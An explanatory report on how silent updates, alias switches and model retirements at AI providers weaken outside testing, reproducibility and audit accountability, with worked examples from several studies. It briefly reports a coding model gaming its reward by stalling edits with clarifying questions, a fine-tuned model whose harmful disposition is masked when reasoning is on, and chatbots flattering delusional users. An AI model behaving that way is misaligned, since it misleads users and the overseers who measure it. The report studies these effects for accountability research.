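# How updates to deployed AI models affect outside assessment and accountability

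## What changes in an AI system after release, and who is trying to assess it?

People mostly use large AI models through hosted services. A person types a request into an app, or a program sends one to an application programming interface (API), and a company's servers return an answer. Because the model stays on those servers, the company can retrain, patch or replace it at any time. Users don't have to install anything and may not notice the change.

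Journalists, academics, auditors and government agencies test AI systems from outside. Their results describe what the servers returned on the day of the test. If the company later changes the system, the results may describe a version that no longer runs anywhere. Some people think this lets AI companies escape scrutiny, while others think scrutiny only has to take a different form.

The provider is the company that trains or hosts a model and decides when it changes. A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or decisions, such as an employer that sorts job applications with one. The served model is everything that works together to answer a request.

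### One request and the parts it passes through

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair software, the product adds settings that the programmer probably never chose before the request reaches a model. One default setting determines how much the model reasons before it answers. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lowered that default from high to medium in its programming tool Claude Code, because long delays could make the screen look frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users found the tool less intelligent, and the company restored the old setting on 7 April. Other defaults affect the handling of long conversations. According to the 30 October entry in OpenAI's public changelog (2026), one of the company's APIs now runs by default, in the background, context compaction, which shortens a conversation's history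 to save space.

The system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before every request, can also change after release. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests. Two models scored 3% lower on one of them, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

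Safety filters can block a request or an answer, and retrieval adds search results or documents to what the model reads. Both can make the same model behave differently from one service to another. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. The Chinese provider DeepSeek adds web search, file reading and safety checks to the model in its app. According to its *Change Log* (2026), DeepSeek did not offer all of these features to outside developers until November 2026, and developers must switch them on. Earlier tests of the API alone therefore did not assess the system that the app's users had.

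A router then picks the machines that will process the request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in load balancing made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, so two people using the same model that day could have come to completely different views of it.

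Finally, a provider can change the weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training. It can retrain them or quantize them, which means storing them at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. Abraham and Bucknall found that, of two services hosting the open model gpt-oss-120b, Together AI disclosed the precision it used and Groq did not. The arithmetic used to run a model can also affect its output. In the same weeks as the routing fault, an update to Anthropic's code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler bug that sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, but only for certain models and batch sizes.

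Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into three layers. The model layer covers the weights and their precision, the system layer covers prompts, filters, retrieval, tools and routing, and the surface layer covers differences between, say, a chatbot and an API. They observe that current rules apply mainly to the model layer, although many changes happen in the other two.

### Names that stay while models change

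Developers request a model by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version of the model, and usually include a date. Others are aliases, which the provider can switch to a newer version at any time.

DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat had ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months. DeepSeek logged them as follows.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
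| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |

The intervals range from seven days to almost five months. Some of the changes were large. For example, the March 2025 release raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. In April 2026 the company switched the name to another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the name in July.

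Even a model name with a version number can refer to different models over time. DeepSeek retrained the model behind deepseek-v4-flash on 31 July 2026, keeping the same architecture and size. In September it retired that model and temporarily routed the name to the next generation, V4.1 Flash. A tester who called deepseek-v4-flash in June, August and late September would have reached three different models.

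Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that affects a model's behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. DeepSeek's ten upgrades were not silent, because the company logged each one, though users could not have detected them from the model's name alone. Anthropic's misrouting of requests was a silent update until the company published an account of it.

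A second distinction, drawn in *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), is between version drift and product drift. Version drift occurs when the model behind a name stays the same but the provider serves it differently, with new filters, hardware or defaults. Product drift occurs when the provider replaces or withdraws the model itself. The routing fault was version drift, while deepseek-chat has gone through repeated product drift. An outsider often cannot tell which has happened, because a closed API shows only that the answers have changed.

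### Why providers keep changing their models

Some updates respond to user complaints. DeepSeek's release of 22 September 2025 addressed reports that the model mixed Chinese and English and produced stray characters. Providers make other updates to cut costs. DeepSeek's update of 17 October 2026 shortened the model's answers and running time and also raised its scores. Facchini ranks competition as the main reason for updates, because providers that compete on capability and price always have a reason to retrain, redirect or retire something. Providers also update models for safety. A provider that learns of a dangerous failure can tighten a filter or retrain the model, and the fix reaches every user of the hosted service without anyone installing it.

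Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that a system nobody updates gradually becomes less suited to its use as the world changes.

Deployed models can change very quickly. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains some of its models on its users' reactions through reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that got higher rewards. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how this works for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In its simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model does best by showing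 one only when *p* exceeds 25%. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version, or checkpoint, and collect data on it before training the next. Release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs its own tests for regressions, and releases the updated model if the test results look good.

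Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain contrast Cursor's frequent updates to Composer with the practice of most other providers, who release a new model under a new name every few months. A named release gives testers a specific version to cite and a date for their results. At Composer's fastest update rate, a month-long study would span more than 140 checkpoints. Cursor also compares versions by giving different ones to different users, so two people testing at the same time may get different versions.

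Some changes between checkpoints are unintended. Composer, for example, learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through its own monitoring and changed the reward. An outsider who tested the model before and after would have measured two different rates but could not have explained the difference. Both models are specialised for coding, though, and Cursor calls its approach unusual, so their pace of updates is at the fast end of the range.

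### Who assesses, and what has to hold still

The public and the press mostly work from single cases. A user or journalist finds a bad answer and publishes it. The finding is convincing if other people can get the same answer, at least until the provider responds. Ordinary users also depend on a model staying stable, because they learn from experience when to trust it. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where even expert users cannot explain why the same input gives a different output after an update.

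Researchers need more. To repeat an experiment, they need the same snapshot with the same settings, and they may need it years later.

Regulators usually rely on audits, in which someone other than a system's maker measures it against a stated standard. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year. During that year, the system in use has to match the one the auditor tested in whatever respect the audit measured. It could change in other respects, provided someone could show that the tested property still held.

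All three groups want their findings to affect the provider, which is a question of accountability. The usual definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. It treats accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity, but they have to be possible, because without them the actor is only giving out information. Bovens also doesn't count openness alone as accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular forum examining it.

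Bovens wrote about European public institutions, but scholars of algorithms have since borrowed his scheme. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, alongside the developers or operators, who are the actors, and the regulators, who are the forum. Hosted models also raise what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot work out who contributed what to an outcome. When a deployer's hiring tool starts to treat applicants differently, the deployer has to answer for it, even though the cause may be a change that only the provider knew about.

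### The two claims

The argument that updates undermine accountability starts with who controls them. Facchini argues that accountability depends on an unstated assumption that whoever explains a system also decides when it changes. With a hosted model, the provider alone decides when to change it, and nothing in an old audit result shows that it is out of date. (When he retested one model a year later under the same identifier, its pattern of bias was significantly different.) This undermines each part of Bovens's accountability relationship: the forum has information about a system that no longer exists, cannot test the provider's answers against that system, and passes judgement on a version nobody uses. This can happen without bad faith, because a provider that promptly fixes the problems its critics expose also removes their evidence. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine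 providers they examined publishes enough information for outsiders to confirm that the model now being served is the one in the safety report.

The opposing case is that the purpose of accountability is to bring about updates. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability for AI as a series of steps from a request for explanation through debate, judgement and sanction to an update to the system. On this view, punishment is only a means to better behaviour in future. Nobody could correct a model that could not be altered, even though it would be easy to test. Also, Bovens's definition concerns conduct, and the company responsible for that conduct is still there after the model has gone. If someone has kept a record, a forum can ask when and why the company changed the model, and after which tests, and judge what it did. *Accountability Capture* (2025) makes the general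 point that any record-keeping can support accountability where it helps an actor give an account to a forum.

DeepSeek already dates its upgrades, and the hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from the content, so that a tester can check later whether anything has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosure, so that users hear about the changes that matter to them. They argue that telling users about every change would overwhelm them with trivial details, while telling them nothing would leave them relying on a system they no longer understand.

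How much such records can be trusted depends a good deal on who keeps them. In spring 2026, Claude Code users noticed the decline, but Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce it. The company then traced three separate causes, published the dates and reversed the changes, which met much of the second claim's requirements. Everything outsiders now know about the dates and causes comes from Anthropic.

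## Can research findings about a hosted model be checked after it changes?

The usual way to check a finding is to repeat the experiment. If the experiment used a hosted model and the results differ, the provider may have changed the model, the answers may have varied by chance, or the original study may have been flawed. Researchers had to sort out these possibilities in 2023, in a dispute about whether OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse.

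### Two versions of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one test, the models had to say whether a number was prime. In the paper's first version, which used 500 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, a result covered in general-press articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In another test, the models wrote programs for 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a coding practice website. LeetCode's automatic judge accepted 52% of the programs from GPT-4's March version and 10% of those from its June version.

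Many users already suspected OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied, and the paper seemed to confirm their suspicion. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They noticed that all 500 numbers in the paper's test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. They then gave the models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30 so that the models could not simply look at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. Neither version was really doing the arithmetic, and in one answer the March version listed every divisor it needed to try but gave its conclusion without trying them.

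The drop in coding scores also had a cause other than worse programming. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which make code display neatly in a chat window, and the judge rejected any submission containing those marks.

Chen and his co-authors later revised the paper. They added 500 composite numbers and scored the programs again with the extra text removed.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
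|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites in equal numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs accepted as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs accepted after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |

On the revised figures, GPT-4 had become better at writing code but still did worse on the number test. Its score there, 51.1%, is about what a model would get by calling every number composite. The March score of 84.0% seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version was guessing too. The choice of composites probably explains this. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could probably recognize the easy ones and guessed on the rest.

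Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which they say come from pre-training, from its behaviour, which they say depends heavily on fine-tuning. Pre-training takes months and the company does not repeat it, whereas fine-tuning is cheaper and companies do it regularly. A model can therefore keep an ability that it no longer shows for a particular prompt. The June version of GPT-4 is an example. When prompted to think step by step about whether a number was prime, it gave answers averaging 3.9 characters, down from 638.3 in March. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the share of answers that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, apparently because the June version capitalised the word inside the brackets.

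Software that expects a lower-case "yes" can't handle a different answer, whether the model's capabilities changed or only its behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the two kinds of change can affect users in much the same way. Their argument covers only updates made by fine-tuning. A provider that points an alias at a different model, as DeepSeek did with deepseek-chat, may change the capabilities as well.

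"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" compared March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI offered these as separate snapshots, so anyone could see that they were different models, and the study was not evidence of a silent update. Narayanan and Kapoor could check the findings quickly by putting new questions to both versions, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had already switched off the March one.

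### Telling a change from noise

Language models pick their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 with 1,506 questions from opinion polls. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, so most of that difference came from changes to the model.

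*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) develops this kind of check into a full method. A model answers questions, such as whether it would take more resources than a task needs, and another model classifies the answers. Before comparing two versions, Kaplan runs a null test, in which one unchanged model answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any gap between the two sets of answers is noise. In 40 such tests on the resource questions, the typical gap was about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

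The noise determines how small a change the method can detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that a test at the 5% significance level would catch 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer. With 35 harmful requests in one wording each, he could detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points. A later researcher who reports "no change" from a safety benchmark that small may therefore have missed a ten-point rise in the model's compliance with harmful requests.

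Kaplan also found that a setting can hide a change completely. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, three quarters of them subtly harmful. He then compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, both models gave good answers to the resource questions about equally often. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful answers gave good ones 30 percentage points less often than the copy. Anyone repeating an experiment on a hosted model therefore needs to know how much the model reasoned the first time. Providers change this default, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. A small cut in reasoning might not matter much, since even a few hundred tokens of it hid most of the difference between Kaplan's two models.

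Kaplan produced all this drift deliberately, in two small open models, so his results are weak evidence of how often providers' updates cause it. The same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points when run on different servers, which gives a rough idea of how large a difference to discount.

The clearest published case of a change under a fixed name involves much larger differences. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how ChatGPT treats users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. The study adapted a benchmark called SpiralBench. A SpiralBench run through OpenAI's API in mid-August 2025, just after GPT-5's release, had used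 the same 14 opening messages. Kirgis and colleagues ran them again in early October.

In August, the model called gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had reversed by roughly as much. GPT-4o, an older model tested the same way, scored roughly the same both times, so it is unlikely that the grading or the simulated user had changed. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and Kaplan points out that nobody has stated how small a change this test could detect, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance.

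Kirgis and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if the model can differ so much the next day. The name they tested is an alias that OpenAI provides so developers can follow the model in ChatGPT, and the other alias in their study hardly changed. Their result does mean that the August finding, though probably correct when SpiralBench published it, no longer held for the model behind the same name eight weeks later. The model had improved by then, so a reader who relied on the old result would have thought it worse than it was.

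Two measurements can show that a model changed, but daily measurements can also show when it changed and whether the change was gradual. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using the ordinary chat interfaces. The chatbots scored 40 decisions by US presidents and 15 imagined reforms from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country.

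Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Runs on consecutive days differed slightly more, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the questions each day. After that, most of the chatbots drifted very little. The exception was the chatbot from the French company Mistral. On 27 September its comments on presidential decisions grew from about 31 characters to about 90, its average confidence dropped from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its scores became milder. They stayed that way for the rest of the month. For five of the eight quantities that Vasilyev tracked, every daily value after the change fell outside the range of the values before it.

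Vasilyev traced the change to Mistral moving his account to a new version of its interface. Mistral had announced the move in its release notes but had not said which model would answer in the new version. The main visible sign was that "incognito" mode had become "Temporary chat". Someone who tested the chatbot once in mid-September and once in October might have concluded that its opinions were slowly softening, or that the first test had been careless.

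Vasilyev found two less certain changes in Anthropic's models. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 said its training knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January, and it also wrote longer comments on those days. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. Vasilyev chose those five days after seeing the data, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. However, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly when he compared all the days before the release with all the days after it. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed during the month, and the cause remains unknown.

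### When the model is withdrawn

A developer may also withdraw a model entirely, so that nothing answers under the old name. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, its model for writing code. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* gives the closing date as 23 March. Codex was a free test version, so OpenAI had made no long-term promise to its users, but many of them were academics. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan counted 96 computer science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. They thought this was an undercount because it left out other venues and unfinished papers, though some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex without depending on it.

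OpenAI advised Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5, but this did little to help researchers check old results. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that if an old experiment gives a different result on a newer model, researchers can't tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong. A mistaken paper about Codex could therefore go uncorrected, and a sound one could lose credibility because nobody could confirm it.

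After complaints, OpenAI promised to keep Codex available to researchers. They had to apply through a form, and OpenAI decided who qualified. Access would last "for a limited period of time", but OpenAI did not say how long.

Models can also disappear from a comparison while their makers still offer them. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 public models on it and found that the organisers had almost stopped showing 205 of them to visitors, while the ranking's code listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 87.8% of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 80% of proprietary ones, a difference much smaller than the overall removal rate. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own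 open-weight models in the ranking.

The removals matter because of how the ranking turns votes into scores. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a strength *π<sub>i</sub>* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at *π<sub>i</sub>*/(*π<sub>i</sub>* + *π<sub>j</sub>*). A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. If A has played B and B has played C, the formula can rank A against C even if they have never played each other. This works only if chains of matches connect all the models and the contests stay similar over time. On Chatbot Arena, visitors' questions have changed. A model removed in 2024 keeps its results from that year's questions, and those results still affect the scores of the models it played.

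Singh and colleagues simulated this with four invented models and 2,000 matches, and changed the type of question halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final order of all four. Because they chose the win rates themselves, the simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking but not how much they distorted the real one.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to mark retired models and explain more clearly how it retires them. It did not contest the count of 205, but it disputed other findings, including one from a test in which the critics entered the same model twice. They received scores of 1069 and 1054 and treated the difference as substantial. LMArena replied, and seems to be right, that the scores' margins of error, around 20 points or more each, overlapped.

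Singh and colleagues also found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replied that it publishes scores only for publicly available models, and that the advantage from private testing is small and fades as new votes come in. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that LMArena's first replies had not addressed the main issue, that the other scores stayed hidden. Later researchers will find these versions even harder to study than Codex, because the public never had access to them and has no record of how they performed.

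### What a later researcher can repeat

Dated snapshots allow the fullest check of a closed model while they remain available. A critic can rerun the original questions and add new ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with their composite numbers. Kapoor and Narayanan reported that in 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only three months. Many journals take longer than that to review a paper. A snapshot also fixes only part of the served model, so results can change under the same identifier, as they did in Facchini's retest. The servers alone can cause a difference of a few points.

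Snapshots for developers may not behave like the chatbot the public uses. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages by hand into ChatGPT's interface and compared the results with the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI's documentation describes the API version as a way to evaluate the chat model. If the two differ this much, rerunning an experiment through the API can confirm an earlier API result but can't show what ChatGPT told its users.

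Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run it years later without depending on the provider, choose the settings and look at its internal activations. Kaplan needed this access for his most surprising result. His fine-tuned model's answers looked normal with reasoning switched on, but readings of its internal state had moved steadily as the share of harmful training data grew. Where possible, he ran the models he was comparing side by side on the same server so that differences between machines would not affect the results. Software and settings can also affect results, so a later researcher needs a record of them as well as the weights.

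Kapoor and Narayanan recommended open models to researchers for these reasons, but accepted that whether companies should release weights is a more complicated question. Switching to an open model makes sense for many studies. For example, a study of programming methods may not depend on which company's model it uses. Switching makes less sense for research on the effects of ChatGPT, because a finding about an open model can be repeatable and still not apply to the product people were using.

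Stored outputs are cheaper than either, and researchers can save them without the provider's help. Others can then score the same answers in a new way. Stored programs were enough to correct the coding result for GPT-4, because someone only had to remove the formatting marks. Kaplan had a second model grade his stored answers on a finer scale. Kirgis and colleagues could make their comparison only because SpiralBench had kept its August results, which included the 14 conversations they needed. Vasilyev has published all 16,500 judgments from his month of testing, so other people can look for changes he missed.

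Stored outputs show only how a model responded to the prompts it was given, so researchers can't use them to see how it would have responded to new ones. If OpenAI had withdrawn the March version of GPT-4 before July 2023, critics could still have seen from the saved answers that all the numbers tested were prime and suspected that the model was guessing, but they couldn't have tested it on composites. Saved conversations are even more limiting because each message depends on the reply before it, so a researcher can't change one message and see how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

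A provider that keeps the weights of a retired model can, at least in principle, let researchers check earlier findings about it. The research programme for Codex was an early example. It also showed the main weakness of this arrangement, which is that the company decides who gets access and for how long, and some applicants may want to check claims that the company would prefer not to have checked. A provider could instead run tests on request and return the answers, but researchers would then have to trust that it had used the right model.

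The old weights may also not be enough to reproduce the old answers. In 2025, users complained about answers affected by routing and compiler faults at Anthropic. Running the same weights on repaired software today would not reproduce those answers. To repeat a test from those weeks, a researcher would also need the serving code, system prompt, filters and hardware settings of the time. Without them, failing to reproduce a complaint would be weak evidence that the complaint was wrong.

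## How long does the result of an audit stay true?

When a hosted model changes, researchers may no longer be able to check an earlier finding. If the finding came from an audit, people may also keep making decisions based on the old result. Under New York City's Local Law 144, for example, employers can rely on a bias audit of an AI hiring tool for up to a year.

Facchini tested whether an audit of a hosted language model stays accurate that long, by running the same one three times over thirteen months.

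### The set-up

Facchini built a screening tool like one a venture capital fund might use. A model read a short pitch for a start-up that made language-learning software, along with the founder's name, pronouns and university. It then decided whether to invest and how many euros to put in.

Facchini varied only the founder's name and university. The 36 names signaled gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing every name with every university gave 216 founder profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

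On 14 September 2025, Facchini tested one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. Exactly a year later he tested six models: the one original he could still access, the successors to all four, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 18 and 19 October 2026 he tested six models again, on the first pitch and five new ones. He made 248,400 calls across the three rounds.

He concentrated on how much the models favoured founders from elite universities because he expected this effect to be large and to appear in every model, which makes a change easier to tell from noise. He doesn't argue that the preference is unfair, since education is not a protected attribute and investors may have good reasons to care about it.

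### One snapshot, a year apart

Facchini could still access one original model, the GPT-4.1 snapshot dated 14 April 2025. He sent it byte-identical copies of the 2025 prompts and compared nine effects: elite education, gender, five origins and two university countries.

He measured each effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. In 2025 GPT-4.1 offered graduates of elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. Its offers had a standard deviation of roughly €36,000, so *d* was 17/36, or 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

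In 2026 the gap was about €13,000 and *d* was 0.37. French founders had an advantage of 0.30 over White American ones in 2025, but it had disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects gave F = 3.29, where a value near 1 would suggest no change, and p = 0.005, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 times. When Facchini ran GPT-4.1 again five weeks later, the education effect was 0.38, so it had changed about ten times as much in a year as in those five weeks.

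The evidence for any single effect is weaker. The fall in the education effect is statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation. But each name appeared in 150 calls, and an auditor needs results that hold beyond these 36 names, so Facchini also ran a stricter test that treats the names as the sample. None of the nine changes was significant on that test after he corrected for the higher chance of a false alarm when testing nine effects. The fall in the education effect had a p-value of 0.585.

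GPT-4.1's answers probably changed, but it is much less certain which of its biases changed. Facchini's only repeat came after the second round, so nobody knows how much the model varied from week to week in 2025.

The cause is unknown too. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, which would be version drift. Facchini can't rule out that OpenAI replaced the model offered under that name.

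How long an audit result stays true depends on what the auditor reported. For example, a 2025 audit that found GPT-4.1 moderately biased towards elite universities would still have been right in 2026, but one that found a bias towards French founders might not have been.

### When a successor takes over

Facchini could no longer access the other three originals in the same way, because Google and Mistral had retired theirs and the hosting company Together AI had removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service. A fund using these models would have had to switch, most likely to the successors. All four successors favoured elite universities too, but by different amounts.

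| Provider | Original model | Average gap | Successor | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €12,966 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | €31,421 | V4 Pro | €75,055 |
| Mistral | Large 2411 | €24,084 | Large 2512 | €19,691 |

These averages count a rejected founder as receiving nothing, which matters for DeepSeek because its models rejected many founders. V3.1 funded graduates of elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the graduates it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With V4 Pro, the gap in the funding rate was 33 points, and the gap in the amount among funded founders was about €9,000. An auditor who measured only the amount given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen by two thirds, although the average gap with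 rejected founders included had more than doubled.

The choice of statistic can also mislead. Mistral's gap in euros fell slightly, though not significantly, while its *d* rose from 0.23 to 0.51. The new model's offers varied much less, so a similar gap was larger relative to the spread. An audit report that gave only *d* would have made the new model look twice as biased as the old one.

Facchini tested only the OpenAI pair on the same day. For the other three, a year passed between the tests of the original and the successor, so the figures combine the effect of a new model with anything else that changed in that time. After correction across all four pairs, the education gap changed significantly only for DeepSeek, and not for OpenAI, where the comparison was cleanest. When he tested all nine effects together, though, every successor differed from its original.

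The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. It favoured elite universities in all sixteen runs of the language-learning pitch. In October 2026 Facchini tested pitches for five other businesses, including bookkeeping software and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. Across six models and six pitches, the bias was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini had predicted a bias in every combination, so his prediction narrowly failed.

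The size of the bias depended a lot on the pitch. In the other five models, it varied between pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. So an auditor who tested only one pitch would have had a poor estimate of the bias even on the day of the test.

Two of the newest models also gave different results within five weeks under the same name. Claude Fable 5.1's education effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that passed the stricter test. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect fell from 0.34 to 0.17, a change that did not pass. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect had varied nearly as much between the two halves of a single run, so Facchini attributes the change to instability. He reran each model only once and can't say whether Claude's change was lasting.

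### How much notice providers give

To find out what providers promise, Facchini examined 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. He classified the passages with help from a language model, but no second person classified them.

| Company | Notice promised before retiring a standard model | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
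| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None stated | 3½ months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

All of these periods are shorter than a year, so on the day of an audit, nobody outside the company can count on the model lasting as long as the audit is officially valid.

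In the two cases where Facchini could compare the notice a company promised with the notice it gave, OpenAI and Mistral each gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice instead of six. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given. OpenAI did give the full six months for GPT-5 and o3. The Mistral case is less certain because Facchini read the policy in October 2026, eight months after Mistral announced the retirement, and the policy may have changed in between.

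Such policies change. In autumn 2024, Anthropic promised in *Model Deprecations* to give six months' notice before retiring most models, and guaranteed at launch that a model would stay available for at least a year. By December 2026, the notice period was 60 days, according to the current *Model deprecations* page. Anthropic still lists an earliest expected retirement date for each model, about a year after release, but it now calls these dates tentative.

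None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes, and all reserved the provider's right to change or discontinue the service. He read only public terms, and large customers may have negotiated better ones.

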